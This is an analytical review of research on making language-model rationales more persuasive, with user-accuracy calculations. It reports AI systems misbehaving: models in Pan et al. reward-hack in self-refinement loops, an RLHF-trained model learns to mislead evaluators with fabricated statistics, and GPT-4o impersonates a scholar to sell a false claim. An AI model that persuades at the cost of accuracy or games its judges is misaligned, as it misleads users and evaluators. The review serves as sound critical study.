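The plain statement left choices essentially unchanged. When the explanation brought out the benefit, 69% of people chose one of the two greener items, and when it appealed to other people's behaviour, 67% did. Picking at random would give 50%. But people gave higher ratings to explanations that included the plain statement, so anyone who measured only ratings would have concluded that it worked.

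Halimeh and colleagues attribute the effect to how the model presented the information, since the environmental attribute was the same in all three versions, but the added content may also have contributed. A sentence about the benefit of recyclable packaging explains why the packaging matters, which the plain version deliberately left out, and a sentence about what most guests do adds a claim about those guests. The experiment therefore shows that a bare fact persuaded less than a fact with a reason attached, but not that wording alone made the difference.

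A prompt can also ask for evidence, which Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers the crucial ingredient in political persuasion by models. But readers may respond to the appearance of evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources helped people identify incorrect answers, and others in which citations increased trust even though they gave weak support. Asking a model to cite sources could therefore help readers who check them but mislead those who only notice that they are there.

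In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to convince other models of false statements. When the prompt only asked them to persuade, the models mostly repeated themselves, and even the best persuader struggled to succeed more than half the time. Success rates rose when the prompt named one of eleven strategies from psychology, such as appealing to authority, appealing to scarcity or making the message easy to process.

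In one case, GPT-4o had to convince another copy of itself that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, when the correct answer was Munich. When told to appeal to authority, it posed as a scholar of European cultural history and cited a Paris institute and a journal study. This convinced the other copy, while a long list of arguments did not. The list worked better than the appeal to authority for another false claim, that the Royal Society of British Artists had adopted Thai as its language.

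No strategy was best for every kind of claim. The listeners were all models, so these results don't show which strategies would work on people. They do support the idea behind the two-plus-two prompt, that a specific instruction works better than a general request to be persuasive.

### Changing the length

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies agents that choose actions by explicit rules about their beliefs, desires and intentions, and finds that their contrastive explanations are significantly shorter than their ordinary ones. This makes sense because an answer to "why this and not that?" can leave out whatever the two options share. For the flu-vaccination arguments, one sentence on whether principle should outweigh consequences would cover the main difference. A prompt could ask a language model for that sentence instead of two sentences for each side.

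An instruction about the length of an explanation can also affect the decision itself. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models risky choices, asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or full mathematical reasoning, and compared their choices with those of a perfectly rational agent. Most conversational models came closer to the rational agent with a one-sentence explanation than with none, but they often did worse with full mathematical reasoning than with one sentence. Claude 4.5 Haiku was something of an exception, since both kinds of explanation moved it away from the rational agent.

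The same thing could happen in argument ranking, because the two-plus-two prompt has the model choose again as well as explain. The model writes its decision first, but the instruction about the reasons is already in its input. A developer who changes the prompt to get better rationales should therefore check whether the recommendations have changed too.

### Changing the tone

In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral to rewrite short texts to sound either more or less persuasive while keeping a similar length. The texts came from news, clickbait, online debates, presidential debates and appeals for charity. For each of the 2,697 pairs of original and rewritten text, three people with degrees in the arts or humanities chose the one with the more persuasive language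 and said how much more persuasive it was.

The models were better at making texts less persuasive than at making them more persuasive. When the prompt asked for less persuasive language, the annotators' majority choice agreed closely with the instruction for every model and every source of texts. Agreement was lower when the prompt asked for more persuasive language, and it was no better than chance for posts from ChangeMyView. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon made these posts difficult for both models and annotators. Of all the sources, these posts are probably the most like rationales, so simply asking a model to sound more persuasive seems like a poor way to improve its rationales.

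Despite the instruction about length, the models also tended to write slightly longer texts when the prompt asked for more persuasion and shorter ones when it asked for less. Llama 3 departed most from the original lengths. If readers prefer the more persuasive version, they may therefore be responding to its length rather than its style.

A prompt can raise persuasiveness without mentioning it. The researchers trained a scoring model on the human judgements and used it to test Llama 3 in different roles, each time asking for a simple paraphrase. Llama 3 made texts less persuasive as a "helpful assistant" but tended to make them more persuasive as a tabloid magazine journalist. As a scientific magazine journalist, it used much less persuasive language. Elaraby and colleagues also gave their models a role, with a prompt that begins "You possess the art of argumentation", so even their original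 rationales came from models told to argue skilfully.

Pauli and colleagues distinguish convincing, which offers evidence and logic for the reader to reason about, from persuading, which uses rhetoric and can be sound or unsound. They measured only persuasive language and didn't check whether the rewritten texts contained fabricated content. They warn that models may invent things when rewriting a text to be more persuasive.

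Confidence is the aspect of tone that affects reliance most directly. Models already tend to sound confident. According to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), their responses favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and rarely include words like "possibly". In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models' stated confidence in their step-by-step explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were. More recently, Eikema and colleagues improved the match between hedging and actual uncertainty, but they used further training, which isn't an option for a developer who can only edit the prompt.

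*Signals, Evidence, and Context* reviews experiments showing that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a model. A developer who tells the model to sound confident may therefore get more users to accept its recommendations. But if the model calls its choice "clearly stronger" every time, a debater can't tell from the wording whether the two arguments were nearly equal or one was far better.

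## Raising persuasiveness through self-refinement

A developer who doesn't know which instruction will produce convincing rationales can use self-refinement, in which a model evaluates its own output and rewrites it, once or repeatedly, without retraining. Elaraby and colleagues tried this too, but it helped much less than their two-plus-two prompt.

### How the loop works

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the method its usual form:

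1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model reads the request and the draft, and criticises the draft against some criterion.
3. The model reads the request, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new version.
4. The loop stops, or goes back to step 2 with the new version.

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as two equations. If x is the request, y(t) the text after t rewrites, f(t) the feedback in round t and M the model, then

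f(t) = M(x, y(t−1), feedback prompt)

y(t) = M(x, y(t−1), f(t), rewriting prompt)

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the text stops improving. Both equations use the same model M with different prompts, so the critique draws on the same knowledge as the writing.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven tasks, from writing dialogue to solving maths problems. People preferred the refined outputs, which also scored higher on automatic metrics, and performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Feedback prompts that contain task-specific information can inflate the gain attributed to the loop, so *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs Self-Refine for up to ten rounds with generic prompts.

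### Convincing or correct

The criterion in step 2 determines which problems the loop can fix. The model in the earlier example answered that New York was farther north than Rome because its winters are colder. If the feedback prompt is about whether the answer is correct, the model may produce the two latitudes and switch to Rome. If the prompt is about whether the rationale is convincing, the obvious improvement is to add support, such as the fact that New York's average January temperature is close to freezing while Rome's is well above it. That fact is true and makes the rationale more convincing, but the answer is still wrong.

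Elaraby and colleagues used the second kind of criterion. In their "evaluate and refine" prompt, they give the model the topic, both arguments, the winning argument and the rationale, and ask whether the rationale is "convincing" in support of the winner. The model either answers yes and writes that no further improvement is needed, or answers no and writes a more persuasive version.

The model can't reply that the other argument should have won. Refinement therefore avoids a risk of the two-plus-two prompt, which has the model choose again and so might change the recommendation by accident. But refinement also can't correct a poor recommendation. If the reasons are weak because the choice was weak, the model can only find reasons that sound stronger.

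### The evaluate-and-refine test

The researchers ran the procedure once on each of Llama2-7B-chat's 30 rationales, and GPT-4 judged the results. The average rank rose from 4.31 to 5.15, a little over a third of the gain from the two-plus-two prompt. The refined rationales placed seventh out of nine sets, one place above the originals and still behind both Vicuna models.

The gain of 0.84 is only slightly larger than its standard error, calculated as if the two sets of ranks were independent, so it could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the sets contain the same text wherever the model approved its original rationale and so aren't independent.

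Approved rationales also lower the average gain, because the model left them unchanged. If it approved half of them, the other half must have risen by about 1.7 ranks on average. Elaraby and colleagues don't report how many the model approved, so it's unclear whether Llama2-7B-chat was bad at rewriting or just seldom did it.

In the researchers' one published example of self-refinement, the rationale about autonomous cars, the model judged its 42-word sentence convincing and returned it word for word. The researchers suggest that models may tend to agree that their own earlier output is persuasive. The reader lost nothing in this case, because the original described the two arguments more accurately than the longer rationale from the two-plus-two prompt did.

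The study's abstract says that either prompting or self-refinement can improve persuasiveness, but the results section says that refinement "did not improve persuasiveness compared to prompting", and the conclusion credits only prompting. These statements use different baselines. Refined rationales were more persuasive than the originals but less persuasive than the prompted ones. The abstract is therefore right in a narrow sense, but it gives the same prominence to prompting's clear gain and refinement's doubtful one.

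The comparison also partly reflects a difference in guidance, as well as the choice between prompting and refinement. In the two-plus-two prompt, the researchers told the model what a persuasive rationale contains, while in the refinement prompt they only asked whether the rationale was convincing. Asking "does this explain why the other argument lost?" in the feedback prompt might have closed much of the gap. The researchers come close to saying this when they conclude that models benefit more from guidance on what persuades.

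### Models that approve their own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, provide stronger evidence that models overrate their own output. They define self-bias as

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own text − the true score)

A positive value means that the model overrates its own output. They measured it in six models on translation, maths problems and writing a text that included about 30 given concepts. In their version of the loop, the model kept a rewrite only if it scored the new text higher than the old one.

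A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, down to a minimum of −25. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4's draft translation described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, which gets the animals, the number and the direction of the change wrong. Xu and colleagues refined this draft twice with GPT-4's own feedback and, separately, twice with feedback from InstructScore, a model that could see a correct translation.

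| Version | Own feedback: GPT-4's score | Own feedback: human score | Outside feedback: human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| First rewrite | −10 | −12 | −2 |
| Second rewrite | 0 | −11 | −1 |

When GPT-4 revised a translation using its own feedback, it replaced "at this point" with "presently" and "he added" with "he elaborated", left the reference to diabetic rats unchanged, and called the translation perfect. InstructScore's feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error but not how to fix it, and GPT-4 then fixed nearly all of them. So GPT-4 could already write a better translation but had not identified the errors in the first one.

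The example is typical of the wider results. When a graduate student scored 50 translations before and after ten rounds of refinement, GPT-4's self-bias had risen from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, but none of the translations had measurably improved. They had become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic metric. This combination is a problem for rationales, because a reader who can't check the content may well judge it by its fluency.

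Self-bias depended somewhat on model size. It levelled off after the fifth round in Llama2-70B but kept growing in the 7B and 13B versions. Elaraby and colleagues asked only Llama2-7B-chat to refine its rationales, and it is the smallest of these sizes, so it was a poor choice for self-refinement.

Self-feedback did help where errors were easy to find. On the concepts task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required concept rose from about 2% at first to about 20% by the fifth round. A missing word is easier to spot than a mistranslation, and much easier than a reason that fails to convince. After the fifth round, progress stalled, even though the model's estimate of its own performance kept rising.

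The same weakness appears in reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models couldn't improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that performance fell on every benchmark in that study after the model tried to correct itself. It also describes research in which models failed to find mistakes reliably even in simple, unambiguous cases. The models in these studies are two or three generations old, and newer ones are surely better at finding mistakes in a calculation. It is less clear that they are better at finding what is unconvincing in their own prose, where weaknesses are not as clear-cut as a wrong digit.

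### Texts that improve only for the judge

A model that keeps rewriting its own text can make it worse while the scores it gives the text go up. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises the score meant to measure progress toward a goal without getting closer to the goal. The term usually applies to training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that reward hacking can also happen within a single conversation.

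The study started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting changes, and another copy acted as the author and rewrote the essay. The process ran for five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, and again with GPT-4 in both. Teachers and humanities graduates scored every version using the same written criteria, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

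When GPT-3.5 judged the essays, its scores were close to the human scores for the originals but much higher for the rewrites. The human scores fell in the last round, while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one rewrite or dropped in the later rounds.

The problem seems to come from the history that the judge and the author share. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so a general inability to recognize bad essays doesn't explain it. When the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one of them saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.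 Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context come to misread the criteria in the same way.

GPT-4 did better. Its scores were still inflated, but human ratings of its essays were rising by the end. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Personal essays are a fairly good stand-in for rationales, since the quality of both is partly a matter of taste and the model can always find something to change. The evaluate-and-refine test avoided the worst of the problem by stopping after one round and using a different model for the final ranking. A developer who ran ten rounds and tracked the model's own scores would have neither protection. Showing the judge only the current version is an easy precaution, but the judge is still a model, and its ratings of persuasiveness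 can still differ from people's.

### ARGUS

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) builds self-refinement into a larger system that writes persuasive articles for or against a given proposition. This differs from explaining a choice the model made itself, but in both cases the text has to support a conclusion that is already fixed.

Before writing, the system searches the web for background and lists what an opposed reader probably believes, fears and values. It uses both to plan two to four subtopics, chooses a main strategy for each (logic, emotion, credibility or evidence), and searches again for material to support particular points. For the proposition "Autonomous cars have safety algorithms", it predicted that sceptics would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so it began the article by defining the term, then gave examples such as automatic emergency braking.

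In the refinement loop, a model scores the drafted article on several dimensions, including persuasiveness, coherence and factual accuracy. If the overall score is too low, the model picks the weakest dimensions and writes instructions for improving them. The system allows at most two rounds and keeps the highest-scoring version in a buffer, so the reader never sees a rewrite that lowered the score.

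Hu compared ARGUS with Self-Refine, with an article written in one pass and with two other methods, using three different models to do the writing and GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.4 also played a reader who disagreed with the article and rated how far it had changed its mind. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, the averages over three sets of propositions are:

| Method | Persuasiveness (0–5) | Factual accuracy (0–5) | Opposed reader (1–10) |
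|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.02 | 3.71 | 7.35 |
| Self-Refine | 3.48 | 3.96 | 7.26 |
| ARGUS | 4.19 | 3.97 | 7.75 |

Compared with a single pass, Self-Refine lowered the persuasiveness score in seven of the nine combinations of writer and proposition set, and raised the accuracy score in seven. Yet when GPT-5.4 compared articles directly on overall quality, it usually rated the Self-Refine version higher. A developer could therefore judge the same rewriting a success or a failure, depending on the score used.

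In a small human test, three students of computer and data science also ranked the five methods' articles on 30 propositions, and ARGUS came out best. The students agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.24 between pairs. Their comments on Self-Refine still fit the scores, since they often found its articles logically clear but flat, or "correct but rigid" in one description.

The human result matters because the model-judged comparison gives ARGUS an advantage. Its refinement loop scores drafts for persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy, value alignment and rhetorical balance, and GPT-5.4's instructions list the same five qualities, so ARGUS was revising its drafts to meet the criteria used to judge them. The improvement Hu reports within the loop, from 3.49 to 3.96 on one set of propositions, should also be read with caution. If a system keeps whichever version scores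 highest, its recorded score can't go down, and some of the rise will be luck in the scoring.

Removing the loop from ARGUS nevertheless hurt its results more than removing the plan or the model of the reader. According to Hu, the loop works well in ARGUS but poorly in Self-Refine because rewriting needs a good draft to start from. This fits the argument-ranking study, where telling the model what to include worked better than asking it to improve what it had.

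### When a separate critic or a factual criterion helps

ARGUS scores the factual accuracy of an article's statements, but not of the side it takes. GPT-5.4's instructions cap the overall score at 2 out of 5 if an article fails to argue for its assigned side. Hu reports that the system fails most sharply when that side contradicts the scientific consensus, because rewriting can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. In such cases, scoring for accuracy can remove false statements but may leave a careful selection of true ones that support a false conclusion.

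If the criterion covers the answer itself, the loop can make the answer better, but often no more than one round of reasoning would. Ao Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, compared several procedures on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions. These are the shares of 200 answers from Llama-3-8B that a model judge found both true and informative:

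| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 61.0% |
| Answer, then explain | 59.5% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 73.0% |
| Answer, then rewrite without criticism | 73.5% |
| Answer, criticise, then rewrite | 73.5% |

Adding criticism to the rewriting brought no improvement, and the rewriting brought almost none over reasoning before answering. Explaining the answer afterwards made no real difference, as one would expect if the answer is already written. Elaraby and colleagues had their models answer first and then explain, so writing the rationale could not improve the models' choices.

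These figures come from a small sample. On the full benchmark of 817 questions, self-critique raised Llama-3-8B's score by only 3.1 points. Which method scores higher also depends on the model and the questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique scored 82.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 75.5% for step-by-step reasoning, but on a general-knowledge quiz it scored 63.7%, compared with 78.8%. Since self-critique takes an extra pass, a developer should at least check that it beats step-by-step reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* recommends that researchers do the same.

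A separate critic brings a different risk, because the model may accept its objections even when they are wrong. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had 17 challengers dispute a model's answers to 327 questions. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 84% of the time when it was wrong and the challenger was right, but only 53% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong. It gave up correct answers much too easily. This can be reconciled with the finding that models approve their own work, because a model that has to look for faults in its own text may find none, while a model that reads someone else's objection is given a fault, real or not.

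Asking Qwen3-8B to reflect on its answer once more barely changed its accuracy after a challenge, which went from 50.0% to 50.1% across nine benchmarks. Abbasloo and Cheng then trained it to argue against its own answers and judge whether each objection held, rewarding it when both its judgement and its final answer matched an answer key. This raised accuracy to 55.9%. Using objections from a larger model during training gave a gain of 5.1 points instead of 5.9, so a stronger critic didn't help. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practice at judging objections, with the answer key showing which judgements were right. The trained model accepted only 53% of correct challenges, down from 84%, but it gained more accuracy by keeping right answers than it lost by rejecting these corrections.

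This method requires retraining, so developers who can only edit prompts can't use it. It also needs questions with known answers, which pairwise argument ranking doesn't have, but a critic could still compare a rationale with the arguments it describes. In the autonomous-cars example, this could have caught the misreading of Argument 2's point about jobs, though it couldn't have settled whether new technology is a better reason than road safety to promote the cars.

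## How persuasiveness comes apart from accuracy

Both the two-plus-two prompt and self-refinement can make a rationale more convincing while the decision behind it stays wrong. The case for thinking that this harms users has three premises:

1. The signal that the developer raises does not depend on whether the decision is right.
2. Models can argue well for wrong decisions.
3. Readers who cannot check a decision accept it when the rationale convinces them.

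If all three premises are true, more persuasive rationales make people more likely to accept the model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones. But there is a serious objection to each premise, and the harm depends on how often the model is right.

### Objections to the premises

Raters' scores might depend on correctness even if the prompt never mentions it. Someone who knows that Rome is farther north than New York will find any rationale for New York unconvincing, so her ratings partly reflect whether the answer is correct. A rater who doesn't know may still mark down wrong answers if they tend to come with weaker reasons, but she can't do this once a developer has strengthened every weak rationale. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Ratings are therefore most likely to reflect correctness when the raters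 know the subject, but these are the people who least need a rationale.

One objection to the idea that models can argue well for wrong decisions is that true claims may be easier to defend. A model defending a wrong decision has to omit, distort or invent evidence rather than just present the real evidence. ARGUS, for example, did worst when it had to argue against the scientific consensus. Researchers can test whether true claims are easier to defend by having models argue for both right and wrong answers. The objection is weaker in pairwise argument ranking, where both options can be free of false claims.

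Readers may also be less passive than this argument implies. They know that models make mistakes, and they can ask someone else or ignore the advice. If they suspect that a developer has tuned the text to convince them, they may discount all of it. They would then avoid some wrong decisions but also miss some right ones, because distrusting every rationale doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

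Model judges, at least, seem to respond to the reasons they are given. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each with a conflicting answer from another model. The models gave in more often when the challenge included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. Presentation also mattered, since the models accepted a rival answer more often when it came as a user's reply than when they compared it side by side with their own.

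### What persuasion does to the user's accuracy

Suppose a user has to choose between two options, one of which is right. A model recommends an option and is right with probability p. The user accepts a share *a* of its right recommendations and a share *b* of its wrong ones, and takes the other option whenever she rejects its advice. She ends up right if she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one:

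accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Now a more persuasive rationale raises both acceptance rates by d. If d is 0.1, for example, a rate of 60% becomes 70%. Her new accuracy is

p × (a + d) + (1 − p) × (1 − b − d)

and subtracting the old accuracy from the new one leaves

change = p × d − (1 − p) × d = d(2p − 1)

Both *a* and *b* have dropped out, so the change doesn't depend on how well she was choosing before. Over 1,000 decisions with d = 0.1, it works out like this:

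| Model is right | Extra right recommendations accepted | Extra wrong recommendations accepted | Change in the user's right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time (p = 0.8) | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| 50% of the time (p = 0.5) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40% of the time (p = 0.4) | 40 | 60 | −20 |

At p = 0.8, her accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, but she also accepts 20 more of the model's errors. The rationales therefore improve average accuracy and increase overreliance, and an evaluation that measures only one of these effects will miss the other. A model with a good overall record can easily have a p of 0.4, which is worse than a coin toss, on a set of questions that happen to mislead it. In argument ranking, p can only mean the chance that the model agrees with the majority of annotators.

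The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong recommendation costs C and rejecting a right one costs R. The change in the expected cost per decision is then

d × [(1 − p) × C − p × R]

so persuasion reduces the cost only if C/R is less than p/(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the limit is 4. If accepting a wrong recommendation is five times as costly as rejecting a right one, the 20 extra errors cost 100 units and the 80 extra right decisions save only 80. The user is worse off even though her accuracy has gone up. With high stakes, a very good model may not be good enough. If a model is right 99% of the time when it calls a wild mushroom edible, a more persuasive rationale benefits the forager only if poisoning is less than 99 times as bad as going without the mushroom.

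If true claims are easier to defend, more persuasive rationales will raise acceptance of right recommendations by more than acceptance of wrong ones. Let d₁ and d₂ be these two increases, and let p be the share of recommendations that are right. The user's accuracy then changes by p × d₁ − (1 − p) × d₂. The less reliable the model, the larger d₁ must be relative to d₂ for the user to gain. At p = 0.8, d₁ must be more than a quarter of d₂, while at p = 0.4 it must be more than one and a half times d₂.

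Assuming that a more persuasive rationale raises acceptance of right and wrong recommendations equally may also understate the harm, because a rationale can only win over users who would otherwise have rejected the recommendation. Suppose a user who is good at spotting errors sees 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them right. She accepts 720 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones, so she makes 860 right decisions, compared with 800 if she had accepted every recommendation. Of the recommendations she rejected, 80 were right and 140 were wrong. If a more persuasive rationale changes her mind in half of these cases, she gains 40 right decisions and loses 70, and her accuracy falls from 86% to 83%. If it changed her mind every time, her accuracy would fall to 80%, the same as the model's.

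So a rationale that overturns a fixed share of users' rejections does harm whenever most of the rejected recommendations were wrong. It can do the most harm to careful users with relevant knowledge.

### Whether more persuasive models choose better

Elaraby and colleagues checked whether the models with the most persuasive rationales were also the best at picking the annotated winner. They scored each model's choices with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's picks that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. They calculated F1 on all the argument pairs, including those they had filtered out before ranking the rationales, and then correlated it with the persuasiveness ranks GPT-4 had assigned.

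Persuasiveness did not correlate significantly with accuracy on either collection of arguments. On the smaller collection, Llama2-70B-chat had the most persuasive rationales but a lower F1 than GPT-4. On the larger one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with the annotators less often than the Vicuna models but ranked higher for persuasiveness. Elaraby and colleagues suggest that the varying quality of the arguments in the larger collection made it harder for models to agree with the annotators about which argument won, but hardly affected how the models defended their choices.

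This is weak evidence that persuasiveness and accuracy are independent, because the comparison includes only seven models. With seven data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A true correlation of 0.5, which would matter a good deal in practice, would usually go undetected.

Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether users can treat a persuasive rationale as a sign of a correct decision. It would have shown that models that choose well also tend to explain well, but such a model can still defend its occasional mistakes as well as its correct choices. To test for this, researchers would have to compare the same model's rationales for right and wrong decisions, and the filter had removed the rationales for wrong decisions before the ranking.

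### Persuasion and factual accuracy in political conversation

There is much better evidence on the related question of whether a model's statements stay true as the model becomes more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model to argue for one of 707 positions. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

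They also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By this standard, 81% of all the claims were accurate.

In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, each with its own strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive one told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a prompt that just said "Be as persuasive as you can". But although it asked for "high-quality facts", only 62% of the claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made with this prompt were accurate, compared with 78% when it had another prompt. The model also made more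 than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a participant would have heard nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

Other ways of changing the model gave these results, in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks each reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
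| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| An instruction to use made-up information (Llama 3.1) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The reward model in the first row was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. A developer who generates several rationales and keeps the one that a model judge finds most convincing is doing much the same thing. In the study, choosing replies this way reduced accuracy slightly. The drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o was much larger, but OpenAI had not released the newer one as a persuasion tool, and only OpenAI knows everything that changed.

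When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. The share of inaccurate claims was also higher, at 30.0% compared with 16.0%.

Falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade. Telling Llama to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive (last row of the table). The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Making more claims seems to have been what worked, with each additional claim associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The errors are most likely a by-product of pushing a model to produce more facts than it can state reliably.

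That is somewhat encouraging, because a model can be persuasive without the errors. Larger models with the same conversational training were both more persuasive and more accurate. So the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy depends on how a developer raises persuasiveness. Using a more capable model may improve the evidence, but demanding more claims from the same model may make it worse. The two-plus-two prompt, which produced the faulty rationale about autonomous cars, is a demand for more claims.

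These political conversations differ from rationales in several ways. The researchers assigned the model a position to argue for, and most such positions have no correct answer, so the figures measure the accuracy of statements, not of decisions. The accuracy of the statistics cited for a policy does not show whether the policy is sound. Conversations also give a model many chances to add claims, although reading a single 200-word message from GPT-4o, which is closer to reading a rationale, still moved opinions by 6.1 points. Finally, a user who reads a rationale about two arguments can see both on the screen, so she can at least check how the model describes them.

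### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a situation closer to that of a user reading a rationale. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages. The model had to pick one of two possible answers to each question and argue for it. They also trained a small coding model to write programs.

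The aim was to see what happens when a model is rewarded for looking right. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's judgements of answers accompanied by arguments, and another imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a couple of simple tests.

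The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
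|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier.

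Before training, the model often argued badly for wrong answers, sometimes defending one option and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their flaws harder to see. In an example about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. An evaluator agreed with it because of the statistics. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's version passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

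As a control, the researchers also trained models on correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Taken at face value, these results strongly support the overall argument. The models rewarded for approval learnt to defend wrong answers well, and people with too little time to check accepted those answers.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) considerably weakened the result by reporting major problems in the code for the question-answering experiments. The reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't reward answers for being correct. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore make the model's answers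 sound right while hardly improving their accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used general preferences as the reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose above 70% during training, and the reward no longer increased while correctness fell. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward and correctness still didn't move in opposite directions. Missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation for the opposite movement in the original experiment. The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments.

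Wen and colleagues replied that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to read it. The reply has some merit as a description of hurried raters, but it doesn't support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a developer who noticed that a model couldn't see most of the text would normally fix it. The programming result is less affected, but about a third of the problem descriptions were also incomplete.

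Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often it happens in practice. Fluri later co-wrote *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research of this general type should meet a higher standard of evidence before anyone bases safety decisions on it.

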